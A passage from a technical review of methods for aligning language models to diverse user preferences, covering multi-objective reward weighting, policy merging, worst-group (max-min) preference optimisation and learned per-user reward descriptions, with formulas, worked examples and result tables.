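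*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets users set targets for some attributes and trains the policy to maximise the rest. Its version of Mistral-7B averaged 7.69 out of 10 across tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against 6.38 for DPO. But the 7.69 comes from using a different setting for each test. With the same setting for every test, the average was 6.26, 6.71 or 5.92, depending on the setting. Requesting maximum harmlessness gave 7.30 for harmlessness but only 4.09 for helpfulness, compared with 7.11 for helpfulness when requesting maximum helpfulness.

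Targets have one clear advantage over linear weights in that they can express a preference for a middle value. Among equally helpful responses, a linear weight on verbosity always favours either the shortest or the longest, depending on its sign. It therefore can't represent the users Shirali and colleagues simulated, who wanted medium-length text, whereas a verbosity target of 2 out of 4 can. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still used SteerLM-style prompts as a baseline.

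### Merging separately trained policies

Another approach trains one policy per reward and combines them afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start every policy from the same pretrained model, train policy $i$ on reward $i$ alone, and then average the parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Changing $\lambda$ gives a new trade-off without further training. Like FedAvg, the method relies on the fact that averaging networks tends to work when they share a starting point. Rame and colleagues require each reward of the merged policy to be at least the weighted average of the separate policies' rewards, and their experiments suggest that this condition holds.

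On two summarisation tasks, merging two policies worked about as well as training a new policy for every weighting of the rewards. The comparison used the area between each trade-off curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. For LLaMA-7B writing news summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factuality, merging scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, merging did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186 for separate training.

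*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied merging to conflicting preferences. It defined three pairs of opposites: answers for a primary-school pupil or a doctoral student, concise or informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. Choosing one from each pair gives eight kinds of user, but six policies, one for each preference, can serve them all. The difference grows with the number of pairs, since ten pairs would need 20 policies but give 1,024 combinations.

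The main alternative to the merged policies was a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. In decided comparisons against all the other methods, GPT-4 preferred the merged policies 55.2% of the time and the single policy 52.5%. Human judges preferred the single policy more often (58.7%) than the merged policies (55.3%). They preferred ordinary RLHF only 46.7% of the time, though it came first when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness.

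Merging makes it easier to add preferences. To add two styles, sassy and sarcastic, Jang and colleagues trained two more policies and left the other six unchanged, but they had to retrain the single policy on all 16 combinations of preferences. With GPT-4 as judge, the merged policies beat the single policy in 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. Wang, Lin and colleagues object that a server must store several models and merge them again whenever the weights change. LoRA, which both soup papers used for language models, greatly reduces the storage and computation this requires because the policies can share the original model and differ only in their adapters.

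### Weights set by the prompt

ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built, has 19 attribute heads and a small network, called a gate, that computes their weights from the prompt. This makes the gate a router. It can emphasise safety for a dangerous request and helpfulness for a maths problem. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

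where the weights $g_i(x)$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The subtraction removes the tendency of other scores to rise with length: the researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM builds on an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and keeps that model's main network frozen. Its heads were fitted by regression on ratings, then its gate was trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from.

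Each pair in RewardBench has one correct answer, so the benchmark does not test how well a model serves users who disagree. ArmoRM could not serve such users, because it gives the same weights to any two people who send the same prompt. It also applies the same length correction to everyone, while DPA treats length as a user preference.

| Method | What developers train | What they store for use | What the user supplies |
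|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | A multi-objective reward model and one policy | One policy | Weights, possibly negative |
| SteerLM | An attribute model and one policy | One policy | Target scores |
| Rewarded soups | One policy per reward | All of these policies | Merging weights |
| Personalised soups | One reward model and one policy per preference | All of these policies | Choices from a list of preferences |
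| ArmoRM | 19 reward heads and a gate | One reward model | Only the prompt |

### Attributes, ratings and weights

A weighted sum can represent only disagreements about how much the listed attributes matter. If two responses have the same score on every attribute, every $v$ produces a tie, however strongly a user prefers one of them. And if two users both value helpfulness but disagree about which answer is more helpful, changing their weights doesn't change the helpfulness scores they share. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not fit a predefined list and may change over time. New policies can extend the list, but someone must first notice the missing preference and collect data on it.

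Scoring more attributes does not always give users more control. In *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so weighting them separately would make little difference.

Collecting the ratings also takes a lot of work. HelpSteer2 needed about 1,000 annotators and at least three ratings of each response to produce 21,362 rated responses, and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations. From up to five annotations of a response, they kept the three that agreed most. They then removed about 10% of the samples, whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. They recognised that such differences might reflect individual preferences, so the filtering probably removed some of the disagreement about helpfulness that weights can't represent.

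A fairly small dataset may be enough to train a good reward model. A 340-billion-parameter model trained on one such dataset, HelpSteer2, scored 92.0% on RewardBench's main categories. Developers can also use ratings from a model, as UltraFeedback does with GPT-4, but then the same standard of helpfulness, set by GPT-4's ratings, applies to every user.

The ratings don't have to come from the people who will use the system. Most of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, but paid contractors supplied the ratings. A DPA user supplies only a few numbers, which weight the reward scores. This counts against the claim that centralised methods in general depend on pooled personal data.

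However, users may not know which weights to choose. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warns that even experienced practitioners can find it very difficult to set them. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If verbosity in the earlier example ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the same $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ would give the long response 52.4 and the short one 46.2, reversing the choice.

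*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a small portfolio of policies to cover many possible weights. This is plausible because a policy that is best for one set of weights is nearly best for similar ones, so users may not need to choose their weights precisely. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a policy with several heads that needs no weights from users, so they don't have to choose any, but they also lose direct control. Other methods learn the weights from a user's choices, and some federated designs learn weights for each client.

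### Gaps in the trade-off curve

Linear weights can also miss good compromises. Suppose three policies have average scores for detail and brevity of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If detail has weight $w$ and brevity $1-w$, the compromise scores 0.4 whatever $w$ is, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 0.5. The compromise is therefore never selected, because it lies where the front is non-convex (curves inward).

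Linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act at random, according to a proof cited in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which also shows that this fails for deterministic policies. For example, choosing between the two extremes by a coin toss gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the compromise. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly finds that the front lies on the boundary of a convex shape whose corners are deterministic policies. Language models normally sample their responses, so these results apply to them in principle.

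This reply is incomplete because the coin toss gives a user who wants moderately detailed answers a very detailed answer half the time and a very brief one the other half. A single network may also be unable to represent the best mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that linear weights cannot in general reach the whole Pareto front, even for simple linear models that share parameters between tasks.

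Qiu and colleagues also warn that weights may give poor control. In the example, the best policy is always brief at $w = 0.49$ and always detailed at $w = 0.51$, while at $w = 0.5$ every mixture of the two is equally good. They recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each objective. With equal weights, the shortfall is 0.5 for either extreme, 0.3 for the compromise and 0.25 for the coin toss. The method therefore selects the compromise if policies must be deterministic and the coin toss otherwise.

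The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also makes the jump more gradual. If the starting model produces each extreme half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the share of detailed answers only from 45% to 55%. For language models, the dent in the curve therefore seems a less serious objection than the limited list of attributes.

Most later work has nevertheless focused on the curve. Evenly spaced weights may not produce evenly spaced trade-offs, so *SURF* (2026) chooses weights that spread the solutions evenly along the curve. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies still combine the rewards into one number, and the ways of doing so now include Tchebycheff scalarisation and weights that change during training.

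Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, tested two methods of adjusting rewards during training. The first keeps the user's weights and multiplies the total reward by a larger factor when the policy reaches a new trade-off that no earlier one dominates. They tested it by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with group relative policy optimisation, using weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 each for conciseness and clarity. Compared with ordinary fixed weights, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.5%. This method changes the size of the reward but not the balance between objectives, so the improvement is not evidence that it reaches the dents in the trade-off curve. The second method changes the balance according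 to how much each objective contributes to learning. It may find a better trade-off, but it is meant for cases where nobody has specified a preference, so the user doesn't choose which one.

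## Training for the worst-served group (2024)

When one policy has to serve everyone, developers must decide how much each group of users counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so by default a group counts for more if it supplies more labels. In 2024, two teams proposed training instead for whichever group the model currently serves worst.

### The max-min aim

Chakraborty and colleagues call their method MaxMin-RLHF. If $F_u(\pi)$ is the expected reward of group $u$ minus the KL penalty, they look for the policy that solves

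$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;F_u(\pi)$$

The aim comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which the economist Amartya Sen discusses in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The rule ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. If one policy gives two groups utilities of 9 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 4, the first has the higher average, but the rule ranks the second higher.

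Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, started instead from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst data distribution in some set rather than the one that produced the training data. Other researchers had already used it to pretrain language models on many topics and to train image classifiers. Here the set contains every possible mixture of the $K$ groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so

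$$\max_{g}\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\alpha}\,\sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that minimising the worst group's loss is the same as training against all mixtures of the groups at once.

In the 70/30 example, the majority prefers A with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.2. If everyone shares one margin $m$, the groups' losses are

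$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maj}} = \ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} = \ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.8m$$

The larger of the two groups' losses is smallest at $m = 0$, where both equal 0.69. Ordinary training gives $m = 0.80$, with losses of 0.45 for the majority and 1.01 for the minority. Moving to $m = 0$ therefore helps the minority but hurts the majority, and raises the average loss across users from 0.62 to 0.69. A policy that started out choosing A and B equally often would continue to do so, which is a compromise rather than personalisation because each group gets the answer it dislikes half the time. If the model could tell the groups apart, their losses could fall to 0.33 and 0.50.

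Ordinary training would also reach $m = 0$ if the majority's labels had 43% of the weight and the minority's had 57%. In practice, worst-group training mostly means searching for such weights.

### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF must identify the groups before it can train for the worst-served one. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one pretrained reward model for each. Training then has two stages.

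1. Each user joins the group whose reward model best predicts all of that user's choices.
2. Each reward model trains on the preference pairs of the users in its group. These two steps repeat until the groups settle.
3. The developers estimate the average reward that the current policy earns from each group's reward model, and pick the group with the lowest.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy towards that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, and the lowest group may change each time.

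Steps 1 and 2 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models with hidden categories. Suppose a user has made three choices. The first reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The products are 0.224 and 0.126, so the user joins the first group. Each user joins only one group, even when the two products are close. Assigning users this way requires no demographic data, but it does require knowing which choices came from the same person.

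In the film-review experiment with GPT-2, this method produced the short, positive reviews that suited both groups. The tests on Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, used the three pairs of opposite preferences from *Personalized Soups*, with GPT-4 simulating the users. Each pair had 60 training users, 30 from each group, and 20 test users. After four iterations, every user was in the right group. This was a fairly easy test, because the simulated users followed opposite instructions.

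The table shows how often GPT-4, judging on each group's behalf, preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The first number in each cell is for the first group named, which is the majority in the last column.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, groups 1:1 | One reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school / doctoral level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
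| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With a 10:1 split, all three minorities preferred the original model to the one trained with a single reward. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from evenly split users, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-served group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points over that column. These gains are weak evidence, because each test used only 50 prompts and a win rate therefore has a standard error of about 7 points. A win rate above 50% for both groups also means only that both preferred the new policy to the old one, and is a poor measure of how close either group came to its ideal.

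Step 3 has a more basic problem, which Shirali and colleagues raised in their objection to comparing rewards between groups. Each group's reward model has an arbitrary zero point, which can determine which group looks worst off. Developers could subtract the average reward that each group's model gives the starting model's answers. The method would then help the group whose reward had improved least, which is a sensible aim but differs from helping the group that is worst off.

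### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh and colleagues avoid the arbitrary zero point by comparing losses, which depend only on differences in reward. Their method, group robust preference optimisation, builds on DPO and so needs no separate reward model. Developers must know each annotator's group, and they add the group's name or number to the prompt. The policy can then answer the same question differently for different groups, provided that users' prompts also include the label.

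The objective is to minimise the worst group's DPO loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds group $g$'s preference pairs. Training alternates between the group weights $\alpha$ and the policy. The weight update multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two groups at equal weight, losses of 0.3 and 0.9 and a step size of 1, the new weights are

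$$\frac{e^{0.3}}{e^{0.3}+e^{0.9}} \approx 0.35, \qquad \frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.3}+e^{0.9}} \approx 0.65$$

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.23 and 0.77. The weights reflect each group's accumulated loss, not just its latest one. The policy then takes an ordinary DPO step with each group's gradient scaled by its new weight, so groups with a history of high losses have more influence.

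The published algorithm processes one preference pair at a time, drawing groups in proportion to their size. It multiplies the loss and the gradient by $N/N_g$, the total number of pairs divided by the number in that group. A group with a tenth of the data is drawn a tenth of the time, but its gradient is multiplied by ten, so its size alone doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters is within $O(T^{-1/2})$ of the best achievable. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore halves the bound. The proof assumes a non-negative, convex and bounded loss with a bounded slope, and parameters that stay within a bounded convex set. These conditions hold when developers train only the last layer of a language model, but not when they train the whole network. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{N/N_{\min}}$,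 where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If that group's share falls from 20% to 1%, the same guarantee takes 20 times as many steps.

Another of their results is that the max-min objective has the same solution as the ordinary one if the policy can respond freely to the group label. Each group then gets its own best policy, so there is no trade-off for the weights to settle. Worst-group training can therefore help with labelled prompts only because real models have limited data, capacity or training time.

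### Synthetic groups and five countries

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 preference pairs, repeated with 20 random seeds. Depending on the version, the groups differed in size (20% and 80%), in which responses they compared, or in both. The baselines were DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and importance sampling. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss that discourages the policy from becoming completely certain. Importance sampling weights each pair inversely to its group's size.

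In the main tests, the robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss and reward error. Reward error is how much reward a group loses by following the model's choice instead of its own best one. Importance sampling came close when the groups differed only in size. It made no difference when they were equally large but compared different responses, because it corrects only for size. The robust methods had the clearest advantage when the groups differed in both size and the responses they compared.

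In these tests, both groups have the same rewards, because the formulas swap both the features and the weights on those features between the groups, and the two swaps cancel. The groups therefore don't disagree, and they conflict only because the model must use one set of parameters for both. An additional experiment keeps the features fixed and swaps only the weights, so the groups do disagree. In that experiment, the robust version of DPO still had the lowest worst-group reward error when the groups compared different responses. The robust version of IPO overfitted and had a higher worst-group reward error than plain IPO.

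The second test used real opinions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues took the data for Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712), and used 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Each prompt named the country. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model, with IPO and with its robust version, using five random seeds.

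The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap in loss between the best- and worst-served countries. It did this by giving more weight to two countries on which the model was already less accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the researchers list the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Both had plenty of data, so their disadvantage would have come from the original model, and weighting by size would not have corrected it. The test sets were small, though. Egypt's had about 57 questions, so a single answer changed its accuracy by nearly two points.

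### What the worst case leaves out

A group can have a high loss even when the model serves it as well as any model could. Suppose one group prefers A to B with probability 0.9, and another, almost indifferent, prefers A with probability 0.55. If the model must give both groups the same reward margin between A and B, worst-group training sets it to 0.20, which is also the best value for the second group alone. The second group's loss is then 0.69, the lowest any model could achieve for it. The first group's loss is 0.62, although it could be as low as 0.33. Raising the margin to 1 would cut the first group's loss by 0.20 and raise the second group's by only 0.08, but worst-group training does not make this change because it minimises only the higher of the two losses.

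Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make the general point that limiting the largest group loss doesn't limit how far each group is from its own best result. One remedy is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss before comparing the groups, but developers would have to estimate that minimum, perhaps by training a separate model for each group.

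Worst-group training can also lower average performance, as it did in the 70/30 example. Ramesh and colleagues therefore propose a mixed objective with a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi}(\pi) = (1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ can be equal or follow group size. At $\chi = 0$ the objective is an ordinary weighted average, and at $\chi = 1$ only the worst group counts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the 70/30 example, $\chi = 0.2$ gives a loss of 0.56 for the majority and 0.82 for the minority. The average is 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 of ordinary training. The solution reaches the full compromise by $\chi = 0.39$ and higher values change nothing, so the useful range can be much narrower than 0 to 1. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$.

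Other methods resolve the conflict differently. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Latham and Moharrami that maximises average welfare while guaranteeing each protected group a minimum. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) aims to make the reward model similarly accurate for every demographic group. Judged by equality alone, accuracies of 60% and 60% would be better than 75% and 65%, although the max-min rule would rank the second pair higher. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. In the 70/30 example, that would mean choosing A about 70% of the time instead of half the time. Preference data can't determine which of these approaches is fairest, because that is a value judgment.

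Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. It also depends on grouping users correctly. If MaxMin-RLHF puts a few users with unusual tastes into a large group, their choices barely affect that group's reward model, and the max-min step doesn't protect them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) recommends keeping groups' preferences separate while learning rewards, but it also relies on fixed clusters and leaves adaptive ones to future work.

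Even with correct labels, this training protects groups rather than individuals. In the Gemma-2B test, an answer that 40% of Nigerians chose could be the preferred response for the whole country, in which case better results for Nigeria would not help the other 60%.

### Small groups, overlapping groups and the majority

A group can be both badly served and too small to supply much data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment and found that under MaxMin-RLHF the minority's results approached the majority's only once its share reached about 20%. This is because each reward model learns only from its own group, so a small minority gets an unreliable model, and the policy then optimises that model's reward.

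Their alternative gives all groups a common layer, the matrix $B$, and each group a small set of weights $w_u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B w_u \rangle$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. Everyone's labels train $B$, and the minority's labels only have to determine how to weight its columns. The published error bound shrinks with the total number of labels regardless of the group's size. This can't be right in general, because a group that supplied no labels would receive the same guarantee. The proof treats the estimation error as if it were the same for every group. Still, the design is a plausible way to learn more from a few labels.

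Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the reviews, both groups valued brevity, but the minority cared more about positive sentiment. For the maths problems, both valued correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. Policies trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the maths problems.

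| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared layer | Maths: MaxMin-RLHF | Maths: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helped most when the minority was small. On the maths problems, MaxMin-RLHF did better with minorities of 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data for its own reward model and sharing restricted it. But MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher at 1% than at 5%, so training may vary considerably from run to run.

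*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) addresses changes within groups. Ordinary worst-group training allows the mix of groups to change after training but assumes that each group will keep sending the same kinds of prompts and expressing the same preferences. TPO also trains against small changes to the prompts' internal representations and allows for some unreliable labels. It can limit how far the group weights move from the groups' shares of the data, which makes training less extreme. In the 70/30 example, a limit of 0.2 would allow weights of 50% and 50%, but not the 43% and 57% of the full compromise. The smallest group still limits the error bound, which falls with the fourth root of that group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group.

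People also belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead learn one distribution over responses for each group, then combine the distributions for the groups a user belongs to. They measure success by distortion, which is the average utility a group would get from its own best fixed distribution divided by the average utility it gets from the learned policy. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group would have got 25% more utility from its own best fixed distribution.

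They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person. Worst-group distortion averaged 1.08 for the group-based method and 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one policy to which people on average prefer no alternative. Choosing a coffee almost at random would have served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did, with a distortion of 1.12. In a second test, with simulated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, the figures were 1.07 for the group-based method and 1.36 for Nash learning. These are good results for using group labels, but Brodkey and colleagues did not compare their method with group robust preference optimisation. Both tests also involved choosing from a short fixed list, which is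 much simpler than writing text.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, try to help minorities without any cost to the majority. They train a specialist reward model for each group, then train one model to reproduce the specialists' margins. This final model receives a user's identifier and past choices instead of a group label, so the developers need to know the groups only during training. On DSP, a dataset with several styles of preference, the results were:

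| Training | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised model (P-RLHF) | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Giving minorities more weight | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Giving minorities more weight lowered the majority's accuracy by about two points, while PAFO left it almost unchanged. On a second dataset, Personal-LLM, extra weight for minorities raised both groups' accuracy above that of the ordinary model, so a trade-off isn't inevitable. On DSP, the personalised model achieved most of the minority's gain without special protection for minorities. Information about the individual user mattered much more there than the choice between an average and a worst-case objective.

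## Learning a short description of each user (2024–2026)

A reward model can take a description of the user as input, alongside the prompt and the response. The methods in this section describe each user with a short list of numbers, inferred from choices the user has already made. The 70/30 example was similar, since a single vote changed the estimate of which group a user belonged to. But these methods don't need anyone to define the groups in advance, and a user can fall anywhere between groups.

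### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder turns a user's past choices into a vector $z$, and a reward network uses $z$ to score new responses. (A later federated method adapts the same idea.) A score takes five steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
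2. For each of the user's past preference pairs, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses.
3. An attention layer merges these results into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of $z$.
4. The system draws $z$ from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
5. The reward network takes $z$ and the embedding of the new response, and returns a score.

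The encoder produces a distribution because a few choices leave some doubt about a person's tastes. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $D_u$ holds the user's past pairs and $q(z \mid D_u)$ is the encoder's distribution. The prior $p(z)$ describes a user about whom nothing is known, and usually has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every entry. The first part, the reconstruction term, is the Bradley-Terry loss with $z$ as an extra input. The second, the divergence term, penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, which discourages it from memorising each user's labels. For one entry of $z$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. It is 0 at the prior and 0.82 for $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The weight $\beta$ has nothing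 to do with the $\beta$ in policy training.

The method needs several labels from each person, linked to one another, but no names or demographic data.

Poddar and colleagues first tested variational preference learning on language with a toy dataset about pets. Two types of simulated user both liked birds most and rabbits least, but disagreed about cats and dogs. A single reward model based on GPT-2 correctly predicted 94.9% of all choices but only 63.3% of the contested ones, while variational preference learning predicted all of them.

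For a harder test, they built UltraFeedback-P from GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. One version, UF-P-2, has two types of user: one chooses the more helpful response and the other chooses the more honest one. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed. With GPT-2, a single reward model was right 49.8% of the time and variational preference learning was right 74.8% of the time. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 47.2% for the single model and 76.4% for variational preference learning. In UF-P-4, which has four types of user, accuracy rose less, from 53.5% to 61.5%.

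A new user had to answer eight questions for UF-P-2 and between two and eight for UF-P-4. The questions came from a fixed pool of 100, or 16 for the Llama model. Every question in the UF-P-2 pool separated the two types of user, so in principle a single answer could identify a user's type, although real users would be harder to classify.

The method still beat a single reward when the researchers reversed 25% of a user's answers, slightly above the 20% error rate implied by the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information and the advantage disappeared.

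Poddar and colleagues also trained simulated robots to act on $z$, which exposed a problem with scale. Rewards might span one point for one value of $z$ and 100 for another, and the larger rewards would then dominate training. To prevent this, the team replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. Choosing the most informative questions also let the robots adapt with about half as many answers. The language experiments tested only reward models, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained with those models would please its users.

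### When the description goes unused

The encoder may learn to give every user the same description, which reduces the model to a single shared reward. Kim and Kim (2026) found this failure, called posterior collapse, in variational preference learning (*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The training objective can itself favour collapse. In the 70/30 example, knowing a user's group cuts the average loss on a label from 0.619 to 0.378, a gain of 0.24. By a standard result in information theory, a $z$ that always identifies the group has an average divergence of at least 0.61. If $\beta = 1$ and the model predicts only one label from each $z$, this divergence outweighs the gain, so the total loss is lower when $z$ ignores the group. A less informative $z$ has a smaller divergence, but its gain is never larger than that divergence.

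Researchers therefore use a very small $\beta$. Poddar and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for the pets and to 0 for UltraFeedback-P, which removes the divergence term. Without that term, nothing stops the encoder from shrinking $\sigma$ towards zero, so $\sigma$ no longer reliably measures uncertainty about the user.

Kim and Kim tried weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003 on the divergence term. On UF-P-4, $z$ collapsed at every weight, with both language models. The term adds almost nothing to the loss at these weights, so it can't be the main cause. Kim and Kim point instead to noisy labels, which make the encoder hard to train, and to a reward network that can predict many choices from the text alone. Once the reward network stops using $z$, even a tiny penalty pushes the encoder back to the prior.

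Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, invents an opposite for each user by reversing all of the user's choices. When the encoder works, the opposite user's $\mu$ is close to $-\mu$ and the variance hardly changes. When it has collapsed, neither changes. The new method therefore adds a penalty that is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way, along with a term that keeps the variances similar. It also allows $z$ a more flexible distribution and adjusts how strongly $z$ affects the reward. Training takes about 2% longer. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was:

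| Method | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided version | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The new method clearly helps on UF-P-4. But on UF-P-2, the original method was no more accurate than a shared reward, even though 91% of the entries of $z$ varied between users. Avoiding collapse therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because $z$ can vary without capturing anything useful about preferences.

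These figures are hard to compare with those of Poddar and colleagues. If two equally common types of user disagree about every pair, a shared reward can't be right more than half the time. The shared reward was right 62.6% of the time here, so Kim and Kim probably used a different mix of pairs or users.

### Weighted sums of learned rewards

A simpler design gives every user the same $K$ base rewards and a personal set of weights:

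$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The formula resembles the one for fixed attribute heads, but here the base rewards $\phi_k$ come from users' choices instead of ratings on named attributes. Once the base rewards are fixed, fitting a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with only $K$ unknowns.

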